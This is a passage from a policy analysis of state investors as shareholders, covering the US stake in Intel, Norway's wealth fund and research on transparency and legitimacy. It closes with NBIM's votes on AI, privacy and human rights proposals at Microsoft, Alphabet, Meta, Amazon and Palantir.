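The US government published no general policy on owning shares before it invested in Intel. The Commerce Department signed the agreement on 22 August 2025, and Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies must file after important events, disclosed the voting terms. Intel, rather than the government, had to publish them because its shares trade on the stock market.

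Under the agreement, the department must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others. It may vote as it likes on:

- actions that would violate the agreement
- attempts to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government
- anything that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal

The department also doesn't have to cast a vote that would break the law. The exception for damage to Intel's relationship with the government could be broad, and might cover, for example, a merger with a foreign company.

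A promise to vote with the board sounds passive, but it gives the board extra votes. Suppose a government owns 10% of a company and the other shareholders split evenly over a proposal that the board supports:

| Voting rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the other shareholders | Citigroup, on most matters | 50% to 50% |
| Don't vote | General Motors, outside core governance issues | 50% to 50% |
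| Vote with the board | Intel, with exceptions | 55% to 45% for the board |

Intel warned its investors about this, saying that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors and over proposals.

The effect did not change any result at Intel's annual meeting of 13 May 2026. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that shareholders elected all 11 directors, approved the board's other proposals and rejected three from shareholders. The most popular of the three, which would have kept the roles of chair and chief executive separate, got about 12% of the votes cast for or against it. Even if the government had held all 433 million shares in the deal and switched from opposing the proposal to supporting it, support would have risen to only about 25%.

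The results give only totals, so they don't show how the government voted. Readers can presume that it followed the board, but only a published vote would show whether it had ever used one of the exceptions, where it would be exercising its own judgment. Americans can look up how the Norwegian fund voted at any US company it owns, but they can't learn from Intel's results how their own Commerce Department voted.

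Intel can in principle sue if the department breaks its promise, so the contract is more binding than anything in Norway's white paper. It should also bind the next administration. But it mainly protects Intel's directors, and a citizen who wanted the government to use its shares differently, or to explain a vote, could not rely on it.

Even Intel's protection is incomplete. The company told investors that enforcement against a government is "inherently uncertain", that no other agency had promised to support the deal, and that the department could change the terms on its own to comply with new federal law.

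### Thirty deals and no official list

By July 2026, the US government had made 30 such deals worth about US$26.7 billion, according to Roytburg, and no official list included them all. At least four agencies handled them. Only one, the Development Finance Corporation, had clear legal authority to own shares, under a law that Congress designed for investments in developing countries. A Treasury spokesperson said that agencies reported their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law behind each one.

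Intel is the best-documented case. Companies with no publicly traded shares, such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, have made no comparable filings, so outsiders may be unable to find out whether the government can vote at all. Some announced deals were closer to outlines than signed agreements. Private organisations have tried to supply the missing information. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, keeps the most complete list, and Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* tracks the terms of each deal and the original documents, "if any".

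In 2026, members of Congress started asking for more oversight of the government's investments. In February, Democrats asked for documents on its stakes in mining companies (S&P Global, 2026). In June, senators proposed guardrails on the Pentagon's investments, according to *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (Williams, 2026). In August, two senior Democrats, Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, asked the GAO to investigate the mining stakes, according to *Dems push GAO to investigate Trump mineral deals* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

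According to a letter on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, many of the planned mines are on federal land, so the government would profit from companies whose use of that land it also regulates. The OECD and Norway try to avoid this conflict by separating ownership from regulation. Disclosure would help outsiders notice when the two roles conflict, but an agency could publish every vote and still be lenient with a mine it partly owned.

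A GAO investigation could uncover a lot about the existing deals, but it would not oblige agencies to publish anything about the next one. A law could do that, though some opponents of state ownership don't want one that also gives the practice a permanent legal basis. One example of this objection is R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), a letter sent in November to the leaders of the two armed services committees. Critics face an awkward choice, since rules for owning shares may make it easier for the government to buy more. But the government has bought shares without such rules, and Congress could require agencies to disclose their existing stakes without authorising any new ones.

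The question will outlast the Trump administration. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives, looking ahead to 2028, are already considering how they could use the stakes for their own goals. At Intel, most of the government's votes would already be committed to the board. Elsewhere, their freedom would depend on the terms of each deal, some of which the public can't read.

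### Can a government keep its policy in a crisis?

A fixed policy could stop a government from acting when it most needs to. For example, a bank may fail over a weekend, leaving a ministry no time to hold a public consultation before rescuing it.

The OECD advises governments to generally avoid improvised interventions, but recognises that they may have to give emergency support. It says they should fully disclose any change to their ownership policy when they make it, even a temporary one, and give their reasons. They should also plan from the start how they will review and end the support.

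During the pandemic, Norway lent money to the airline Norwegian Air Shuttle on terms that allowed the government to convert the loan into shares. The Norwegian government reported that in 2025 it sold part of the loan back to the airline, converted the rest into shares and sold those too. The US government took longer to sell its shares in General Motors, finishing by the end of 2013.

Explaining a departure from the policy is easy in a real emergency, when the reasons are usually obvious. The OECD's answer has a weakness, because the government itself decides what counts as an emergency, and having to explain its decision restrains it only if somebody can reject the explanation. Market-sensitive negotiations may justify delaying publication, but not indefinitely.

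The answer also assumes that a government has an ownership policy. When the US government invested in Intel, critics could ask it to justify the deal, but there was no published rule they could use to show that it had made an exception.

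## Do published reasons make people accept a decision?

Governments that publish what they do as shareholders often expect the public to trust them more for it. In its 2026 white paper on the pension fund, the Norwegian government called transparency "important for maintaining the legitimacy of the Fund", but added that protecting the fund's financial interests may sometimes require limiting openness. In the full Norwegian text, Finansdepartementet's *Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026), the finance ministry went further and called openness a precondition for trust. Its only evidence there was that the fund does well in international comparisons of openness. Those comparisons measure how much a fund publishes, so a high ranking doesn't show that citizens trust the fund.

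The exception for financial interests is sensible while the fund is still selling its shares. The reason for keeping a company's name secret long after the sale, as happens with risk-based divestments, is less clear. The government's statement sets no time limit on the exception.

The idea that openness and trust are linked has been studied less than its popularity suggests. Naurin noted in *Open procedures and public legitimacy* that researchers had mostly studied how openness affects the people being watched, rather than the people watching.

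### Rightful decisions and accepted ones

When a government says that openness makes a fund legitimate, it could mean that the fund's decisions are rightfully made or that people accept them. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on public health ethics, gives the example of someone who thinks a criminal defendant is guilty but can still accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate if the trial was fair. Surveys and experiments measure only acceptance, so judging whether a decision was rightfully made requires a standard for the procedure.

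### Four conditions, applied to votes and exclusions

According to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed such a standard in 1997 for American health insurers, which had to refuse some treatments and explain why. Daniels and Sabin thought people would agree more easily on a fair process than on principles for rationing care. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes their four conditions in detail. The table applies these conditions to NBIM's voting record and to the Council on Ethics' exclusion recommendations as they worked until November 2025.

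| Condition | Voting record | Exclusion recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity:** the public can see the decision and the reasons for it | Partly met. Every vote is public, but most votes for the board come without a reason | Mostly met. The public got full reasons, though only after the sale and not for cases the Council dropped |
| **Relevance:** the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would consider relevant | Partly met. Some reasons are specific, but standard text often names no evidence | Mostly met. The Council tied facts about the company to a published criterion |
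| **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and new arguments can change it | Barely met. Critics have a few days to object, but NBIM need not answer | Partly met. The company could comment on a draft and ask for a reassessment, but by the same Council |
| **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure the other three are met | Partly met. The ministry's mandate demands openness, but NBIM decides which votes to explain | Mostly met while the guidelines applied. They required reasons when the bank disagreed with the Council |

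Both kinds of document score lowest on allowing appeals, though someone else might score a few of these differently. This is a serious weakness, because Daniels and Sabin wanted people who lose from a decision to be able to contest it. If the Council decided not to pursue the owner of a polluting mine, people living beside the mine had no way to contest that decision.

The standard doesn't fit shareholder votes perfectly. A patient whose insurer refuses an operation has an obvious claim to a hearing, but an investor with 1.5% of a company's votes rarely deprives anyone of anything. Hearing appeals on more than 100,000 votes a year would also be impractical. The investor could instead let people contest its voting guidelines, which decide most of the votes.

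Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee that the public will be content. Daniels and Sabin expected public reasons to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected, but *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* notes that they described their claims as normative, that is, mainly about how institutions ought to decide.

The conditions may not be necessary for public support either. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examined an Israeli committee that helps decide which medical technologies the public health system covers. No statute obliges the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, and the committee only partly meets the enforcement condition. Yet the study found stable support for it in public debate, mainly because people saw it as professional, objective and transparent. The study wasn't a controlled test, so it can't show how much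 of the support came from transparency.

### Reasons afterwards or an open door?

The best-known experiments come from Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, and several co-authors. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) gave groups of participants different versions of a short invented story in which a school adopted new rules of conduct. Some participants read the reasons for the rules, while others saw the discussion that had led to them.

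People were more willing to accept how the school had decided if they learned the reasoning. Explaining the decision carefully after a closed meeting worked about as well as letting people watch. Open meetings did better only when the people watching saw a respectful and rational discussion, which doesn't always happen in real meetings.

De Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, drew together five experiments and similarly concluded that giving people mainly the justification for a decision could work as well as more demanding forms of openness, or better. It also found that transparency could reduce acceptance, most notably when a decision involved life and death. Some exclusion cases concern weapons and wars, so publishing the reasoning might upset people as well as reassure them, though none of the five experiments was about investments.

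These results pose a problem for critics of the Gjedrem committee's plan to keep the Council's advice private. If the bank explained its exclusions well, public acceptance might barely fall, even though the bank would be less accountable because outsiders could no longer compare its reasons with the advice.

*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) summarises the results of two later experiments on a harder decision, the closure of a fictional school. In the first, 2,911 Swedes read about the closure as members of the public, and half were told that a friend's child went to the school. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child was a pupil there. The researchers varied how the politicians announced the decision, whether they explained it and whether parents had a say in how to carry it out.

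All three measures made the decision more acceptable, most clearly among the imagined parents. They helped whether or not the politicians had consulted parents beforehand. This suggests that explaining a decision is worthwhile even after a poor process, which is encouraging for a fund that can't consult anyone before most of its votes. But a government could also use good explanations to win acceptance for decisions it had made unfairly. De Fine Licht and her co-authors stress that written stories differ from real politics, where people may have much more to lose.

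### A test with real regulators

Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues studied a setting closer to a state investor's work in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* They surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about three real regulators, which oversee schools, health care and financial markets. Each participant read about one regulator. A control group read only a general description, while four other groups also read a story in which the regulator gave an offender a second chance and punished it a year later. All four groups learned what the regulator had decided, but one was also told how it had decided, another why, and another both.

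Participants who read about the decision trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but the effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. Across the three regulators, there was no clear difference in trust between participants who read only the decision and those who also read the reasons for it.

The results varied by regulator:

| Regulator | Did information about the decision raise trust? | Did reasons help more than other information? |
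|---|---|---|
| Schools | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Yes | No |
| Financial markets | No clear effect | No |

The result for schools may show that reasons matter more when people dislike a decision, because they have more cause to examine the argument for it. Participants considered the school decision the most difficult of the three and agreed with it less, perhaps because the punishment was a fine that would take money from pupils. If reasons do matter more for unpopular decisions, NBIM should concentrate its explanations on its most contentious votes.

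The financial regulator, probably the closest match to NBIM, was the only agency for which openness had no clear effect. Only 28% of participants had a reasonably good idea of what it does, compared with 59% for the schools inspectorate. The researchers suggest that information is less likely to make an agency feel familiar when its work is abstract and technical. But each group had only about 100 people per regulator, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

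The control group read nothing about the offender, so the rise in trust may have come from seeing a regulator punish someone, which people generally liked, and not from openness. Three of the six authors worked for the regulators in the study, which gave them realistic cases but also an interest in the result.

### Looking open may matter more than being open

Most Norwegians will never read any of the voting record, so if publication affects their trust, it is probably because they know or believe that the fund is open. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* tested the effects of actual and perceived openness with 1,099 participants. Those who thought politicians had decided openly judged the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impression of openness came largely from cues, such as statements by outsiders, and much less from how open the process had been.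 Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

The fund's good score in international comparisons is such a cue. If the finding applies to real institutions, a high ranking could protect the fund's reputation for years after it started publishing less, while an improvement in its voting explanations might go unnoticed. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) adds to these doubts. It reports two survey experiments on openness that people know about but don't use, and concludes that the popular belief that transparency increases trust needs more critical examination.

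Secrecy may still reduce support for a decision. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a survey experiment in Germany, found that people supported a policy less when the negotiations behind it were not transparent. Complaints about secret trade talks with the United States and Canada had prompted the study. Norway might therefore gain little trust by publishing more votes but lose some by withdrawing information people have come to expect.

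People also accept decisions because they like the outcome, and this effect competes with all the others. In the two population survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents who got the outcome they wanted found the decision much more acceptable than those who didn't. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people on how AI systems should share out resources, a favourable outcome was the best single predictor of whether participants accepted the system. A well-written explanation of why the fund can keep its shares in Israeli food producers is unlikely to persuade a Norwegian who thinks it should own no Israeli shares.

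### Disclosure without an audience or a sanction

The philosopher Onora O'Neill offered one explanation for these weak effects in *Transparency and the ethics of communication* (2006). She argued that transparency only removes secrecy, while communication also requires that an audience can follow what it is told and judge whether to believe it. On this view, NBIM does not communicate its reasons for a vote merely by putting a paragraph on a website. The school-closure experiments fit this argument well, since it helped when politicians took the decision directly to the people affected.

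One reply to O'Neill's objection is that journalists and campaigners communicate the voting record to the public. Future in Our Hands, for example, uses the record to write a short report on climate votes, and Reuters brings that report to a wider audience. This works for subjects that organised groups campaign on. Few people campaign about auditors or the issue of new shares, so the objection still applies to those subjects.

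In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox, who studies accountability in international development, separates "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which does not. The reasons for an exclusion were mostly clear in this sense, while much of NBIM's standard text is close to opaque. But Fox argues that even clear information may only make an institution answer questions, and that stronger accountability also needs sanctions or some remedy for the people harmed. Bovens likewise requires at least the possibility of consequences.

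Defenders of disclosure can answer that it helps those who already have the power to use it. Norway's Auditor General used state-owned companies' published self-ratings to question ten ministries. But the next ownership report left those ratings out, roughly as Fox would have predicted. His objection is weaker against claims about public acceptance, since participants in the experiments responded to explanations without any promise of sanctions.

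The number of votes is a practical problem for readers. NBIM voted on more than 68,000 items in 2008 and on 108,325 proposals in 2025. At ten seconds each, reading the 2025 votes would take about 300 hours, or eight working weeks. Anyone interested in one company can look it up without reading the rest. Readers could also skip the votes that backed the board, but they would miss any controversial vote in favour and still have about 6,400 management proposals that NBIM did not support to read.

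NBIM already writes longer explanations for some votes, but it chooses which ones. A committee of the Storting could instead pick, say, 50 votes a year for NBIM to explain in detail. Members would probably choose votes that embarrassed somebody, but those votes often need explaining most.

### What Norwegians think of their fund

Clark and Monk's *Resource wealth and the ethics of global investment* made the fullest case that the fund's ethical procedure sustains its legitimacy at home. When they wrote, the finance minister still decided on exclusions. In their view, the fund had support across party lines because its decisions represented the public's values and a minister answered for them. The process might matter more than any single result, because people who trusted it might accept a decision to keep a company even if they had wanted it excluded.

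They admitted that, judged as an investment manager, the fund had an inflexible structure that mixed politics with finance, but they presumed that these were "costs willingly borne by the public". They also showed how useful the procedure was to ministers. When politicians demanded that the fund sell its shares in the French oil company Total over its business in Myanmar, the new Council gave the minister a way to postpone the decision. Afterwards, the government could hardly reject the Council's advice out of hand.

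Clark and Monk talked to people at the ministry, NBIM and the Council, but they reached their claim about the public by argument, not from a survey. The events of 2025 don't support it very well. The procedure was still in place, yet it satisfied neither the parties that wanted more sales nor the majority that suspended exclusions. Defenders of the theory could reply that by then no minister answered for the individual decisions. The government now bases the fund's legitimacy on a clear distance between politicians and individual investments, which is nearly the opposite of Clark and Monk's view.

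Survey evidence could help settle this, but there is very little. DFØ (2025), the Norwegian agency for public administration, surveyed about 16,000 people in September and October 2025, just after the fund divested from Caterpillar. Of those surveyed, 57% trusted the government, 58% the Storting and 51% the public administration. Trust in the government and the Storting had risen since 2023, so the argument over the fund evidently did not cause a general collapse of trust. But these figures don't measure trust in the fund, and many other things affect them.

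Tønnessen's master's thesis, *The Norwegian Paradox* (2026), examines how Norwegians' perceptions of the fund shape their view of the economy. Tønnessen notes that researchers have studied such attitudes less than the economic effects of sovereign wealth funds. There seems to be no published figure for how many Norwegians know that the fund's votes are public, or how many could name one of its ethical criteria.

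No study isolates the effect of publishing votes on public trust in a state investor. The experiments on schools and regulators are the nearest substitute, and their results differ on how much reasons add to acceptance. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly simply by showing randomly chosen Norwegians a real vote with no explanation, with NBIM's standard text or with a reason specific to the company, then asking whether they accepted the vote and trusted the fund. The test would need to include votes that participants disliked and a group told only that the voting record exists. Norges Bank already supports research on responsible investment, so it could help pay for the test.

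## What do published votes show about state investors and AI companies?

The Norwegian fund's two largest holdings in mid-2025 were Nvidia and Microsoft, Fouche and Adomaitis of Reuters reported, so its voting record is a good place to look for a state investor's views on AI. Its votes at five technology companies between December 2025 and June 2026 show quite a lot about its views on surveillance, privacy and shareholders' rights, but almost nothing about its views on AI safety.

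Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir had 33 shareholder proposals on their ballots at those meetings. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) supported 12 of the 33. Twelve of the proposals have titles that mention AI or data centres, and NBIM supported only two of these. None of the titles mentions catastrophic risk or the safety of AI models.

### What NBIM expects of companies

NBIM published its views on AI in August 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, NBIM holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI, and places a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems. Their checks should be proportionate to the effects a system could have, including on wider society. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) reports that NBIM also expects companies to manage the risks of their AI, be transparent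 about it and be able to explain it. NBIM's *Consumer interests* adds expectations on privacy, security, non-discrimination and "human oversight and control".

NBIM sent its views to the boards of 60 of its largest companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). NBIM's governance chief said that board members should together know the company's AI policy, whether its uses of AI are high-risk and where customers encounter them, but that a board doesn't need an AI expert. She thought many boards had a lot to learn.

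These expectations are broad enough to cover most things that could go wrong with AI. "Human oversight and control" could apply to a chatbot that gives bad financial advice or to a model that ignores its operators' instructions. But the expectations include no rule as definite as NBIM's on the number of women on a board, so a reader could not use them to predict NBIM's vote on, say, a report about training data.

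### Two human rights proposals at Microsoft

On 30 November 2025, two news agencies gave what looked like opposite accounts of NBIM's plans for Microsoft's annual meeting. Reuters reported that NBIM would support a human rights proposal against the board's advice. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported for Bloomberg that NBIM was backing Microsoft on human rights. Both were right, because there were two proposals, which Norges Bank Investment Management listed next to each other on its page for the meeting:

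- Proposal 8 asked for a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. NBIM supported it.
- Proposal 9 asked Microsoft to assess its human rights due diligence, the checks meant to stop its products contributing to abuses. NBIM opposed it.

*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026) reports that Proposal 8 got over 27% support and Proposal 9 got over 26%. NBIM's 1.35% stake could account for most of the difference. That might suggest that few investors followed NBIM's lead, but one pair of proposals on different subjects is very little evidence.

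Proposal 9 followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft products for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft investigated, found that customers had broken its rules by storing surveillance data on its cloud services, and disabled some of the software. NBIM gave the same reason as at Exxon, its standard one, that it saw no significant gaps in how the company handled the risk.

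One defence of that judgment is that Microsoft found the misuse and acted on it. The proposal's supporters reply that Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and that the company began a second only after journalists had reported it. ADL (2025), the American organisation against antisemitism, and its affiliated investment adviser JLens opposed the proposal for a different reason, arguing that it targeted Israel. NBIM's text doesn't address any of these arguments, so readers can't tell which of them NBIM found convincing.

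The lack of an explanation mattered more because Norway had suspended exclusions three weeks earlier, so the Council on Ethics could no longer publish a recommendation on Microsoft. NBIM's standard paragraph was therefore the closest thing to a public judgment from the fund on how the company handled this risk.

A similar proposal is on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. It asks for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers, including armies, from misusing its AI and cloud services. The investors behind it hold more than US$300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with US$80 million in 2025. Microsoft published a summary of its second review in June 2026, but the proposal's supporters complain that the summary doesn't explain the review's methods or specific findings. NBIM could reasonably treat the summary as progress or as evidence of a gap in reporting.

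### The votes of 2026

The table covers the main proposals about AI, data and energy at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. The results, which include the founders' votes, come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The companies' boards opposed every proposal listed.

| Request | Company | NBIM's vote | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
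| Report on risks to customers' data, including government surveillance | Alphabet | For | 6.0% |
| Commission an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | For | 9.3% |
| Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Alphabet | Against | 12.2% |
| Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Meta | Against | 10.2% |
| Add AI risks to the audit committee's duties | Alphabet | Against | 3.7% |
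| Report on how data centres affect climate goals | Amazon | Against | 18.4% |
| Report on how data centres affect climate goals | Alphabet | Against | 7.3% |
| Report on how data centres affect climate goals | Meta | Against | 6.9% |
| Report on water use and AI development | Alphabet | Against | 1.5% |

Norges Bank Investment Management supported five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta. The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026) explains that one asked for an assessment of the risks of collecting people's conversations with AI chatbots to personalise advertising and content. That proposal must have received at most 18.4% of the vote, since Glass Lewis reports this as the highest result for any AI proposal at the three companies. The other four concerned human rights due diligence, antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms, equal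 voting rights, and publishing results by class of share.

Norges Bank Investment Management supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration agencies. Two concerned human rights and the third political spending. An order of Catholic nuns asked the company to publish a human rights impact assessment, citing an 84% rise in US immigration detentions, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir*. A member of the order later said that 56% of investors other than insiders had voted for its proposal, but Palantir's founders have enough votes to defeat any such proposal.

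Norges Bank Investment Management rejected everything that shareholders proposed at Amazon.

NBIM supported nearly every request for information about human rights and rejected every request about AI's energy or water use. On data, it supported the chatbot assessment but rejected the reports on training data. At Microsoft, it had also rejected proposals on the oversight of AI data, censorship in generative AI, and the use of AI in oil and gas production.

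The investor's published reasons don't explain this pattern. Across the five companies, it gave one standard paragraph as its reason for nine votes in favour and another for 14 votes against.

NBIM's votes at Alphabet and Microsoft show the problem most clearly. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Alphabet proposal on customers' data concerned government surveillance, and that its sponsors cited Project Nimbus, the company's US$1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Alphabet replied that it already had strong safeguards and disclosed enough about them. The dispute over Proposal 9 at Microsoft was much like this one, but NBIM supported the shareholders at Alphabet and the board at Microsoft.

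There may be a good reason for this. Microsoft had investigated and cut off some services, and the two proposals asked for different reports. NBIM may also have changed its mind in the six months between the meetings. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review at software developing firm* (2026), a Bloomberg story, suggests that political pressure in Norway was affecting NBIM's votes, and points out that Amnesty and several parties had criticised the fund's investment in Palantir. The votes fit that explanation too, and NBIM could have rebutted it more easily if it had given specific reasons for them.

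### Do the votes follow from the expectations?

NBIM's vote on Meta's chatbots follows fairly directly from its expectations of companies, which list privacy as a priority. Its support for an outside review of misinformation does too, because NBIM asks companies to consider risks to society.

NBIM's votes on training data at Meta and Alphabet are harder to reconcile with its view that companies should be transparent about AI. The proposals asked for a report on the risks of using other people's data improperly. Their sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, is a conservative advocacy group whose other aims NBIM may not share, but other investors were more willing to support the request. Glass Lewis found that it was the season's most popular AI proposal among shareholders without special voting rights. NBIM may have thought that the two companies already disclosed enough, but if so,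 it could have named the disclosures.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) opposed the proposal on Alphabet's audit committee, although the proposal appears to directly apply NBIM's principle that boards are accountable for AI. The vote is defensible because a board can be accountable without assigning that responsibility to a particular committee. In opposing the proposal, Alphabet cited the separate Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. But that committee met only once in 2025, while the audit committee met 13 times, so an investor could also have doubted that the new committee was doing much. NBIM's standard text mentions neither committee.

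NBIM could have enforced its expectations by voting against directors. At these five companies it opposed only two directors, neither over AI. It voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft because he was both chair and chief executive, and withheld its vote from John Elkann at Meta because he missed too many meetings. It supported Mark Zuckerberg, who has held both roles at Meta for more than a decade. NBIM may have applied its exception for founders, though that exception applies only "for a limited period".

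### No vote on catastrophic risk

The ballots covered human rights, privacy, misinformation, energy and water. Judging by their titles, no proposals at the five companies concerned the danger that an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. Nor did any concern how a company tests a model before releasing it, or who can stop a release. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee comes closest, because "AI-related risk" could include these dangers.

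This gap is due more to the people who file proposals than to NBIM. At Alphabet, religious, labour-linked and values-based investors filed six of the ten proposals, and conservative investors and campaign groups filed the other four. All of them raised subjects they already cared about. An investor worried about catastrophic risk would have to file its own proposal or persuade one of these groups to do it.

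Judging by its guidelines, NBIM might well vote for a request to publish safety test results, since it often supports reasonable requests for disclosure. It would probably vote against a request to delay a model's release, because it rejects proposals that set a company's strategy. It may also discuss safety with companies in private.

So the voting record is no evidence that NBIM is indifferent to AI safety, and no evidence that it takes the subject seriously either.

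### Low support and powerful founders

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received average support of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The number of such proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

The latest fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors lost interest, because the proposals change each year. Those that came back did about as well as before:

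| Repeated proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and climate goals, Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Training data, Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Training data, Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |

(Glass Lewis's method of calculating support differs slightly from the one used for the Alphabet figures above.) A new proposal asking Amazon to set up an advisory council on AI that included workers' representatives also lowered the 2026 average a little, as it received 0.001% support. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists it among five shareholder proposals presented at the meeting, but NBIM's page lists only the other four. Someone probably raised it at the meeting itself, after investors voting by proxy had sent their instructions.

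Dual-class shares reduce the percentages much more. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold special shares with ten votes each, which gave them 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet in 2026. If all Meta shareholders vote and the founder opposes a proposal, the official result is 19.6% in favour when half of the other votes support it. Even when all of them do, the result is 39.2% and the proposal fails.

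*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support without the ten-vote shares, assuming that all of them voted with the board. Excluding them raises support for the training-data proposal from 12.2% to 37.6%, for the misinformation assessment from 9.3% to 28.6%, and for giving every share one vote from 31.1% to 95.9%. The last figure may be too high, because directors and executives own only 92.2% of the ten-vote shares. If the owners of the other 7.8% hadn't voted, support outside the ten-vote shares would be about 82%. Either way, most outside investors seem to want equal voting rights, which the founders can block.

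Meta's shareholders also voted on equal voting rights, and that proposal received 26.5% support, compared with 10.2% for a proposal on training data. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a newsletter for large investors, called the 26.5% vote the "high-water mark" of a pattern of failed AI proposals, although it was not a vote on AI.

NBIM supported equal voting at both Meta and Palantir, which would increase its own share of the votes. It owns 1.2% of Meta's shares but has only 0.5% of the votes, The Next Web reported. At Palantir, it has 1.22% of the shares and 0.89% of the votes, according to ThePrint, while the co-founders Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen have permanent control of the board. The studies of NBIM's early announcements suggest that other investors sometimes follow its lead, but even together they can't outvote these founders.

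A failed vote can still have some effect. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the campaign on customers' data at Alphabet, said that NBIM's support showed the concern went beyond "a handful of investors". Companies may want to avoid that kind of publicity, or may make a change to try to head off a proposal. Alphabet created its new risk committee before the meeting, though nothing shows that shareholders' interest in AI was the reason.

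### Proposals that never reach the ballot

A voting record can show an investor's view only on matters that come to a vote, and American companies are gaining more control over which matters do. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to include shareholders' proposals that meet certain conditions in their voting papers. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a proposal out, but in the 2026 season the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests.

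Amazon took advantage of this. In 2025, it tried to exclude 12 proposals, and the staff agreed with it on only five. Investors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot. Their subjects included AI and human rights, according to Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. NBIM rejected every shareholder proposal on Amazon's ballot, but it could not vote on those the company had excluded. Alphabet excluded at most one proposal, and Meta didn't try to exclude any.

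The SEC has since proposed to abolish the rule. Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' rights to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, which has filed the same request at Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). On 1 December 2026, McRitchie was still urging campaigners to ask Congress to oppose the SEC's plan (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*).

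If the rule is repealed, companies that don't make similar promises may find it easier to keep AI proposals off their ballots. NBIM could still publish every vote, but the public would learn less about its views on AI, because the remaining votes would mostly be on directors, auditors and pay. NBIM would then need to explain its votes on directors in more detail to show the public what it thought of a company's AI policies.

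### State investors in private AI developers

The Norwegian fund's voting record covers listed companies, but state investors also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI while they were private. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024. Two months later, xAI named MGX and the wealth funds of Qatar and Oman among its investors. Anthropic named Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its round of September 2025.

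Announcements like these usually name the investors without revealing how many shares each bought or what rights came with them. A private company can give one investor a board seat, another regular information about its finances and a third no vote, and it generally doesn't have to publish those terms. Citizens of Singapore or Qatar can therefore learn that their state has invested in an AI developer but not whether the state has any say over how the developer handles safety.

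Shares in these companies may also give investors less influence than usual. Anthropic gave an independent trust the power to elect a majority of its directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation received the right to appoint the company's board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A state investor could therefore own a valuable stake in either company and have little influence over who runs it.

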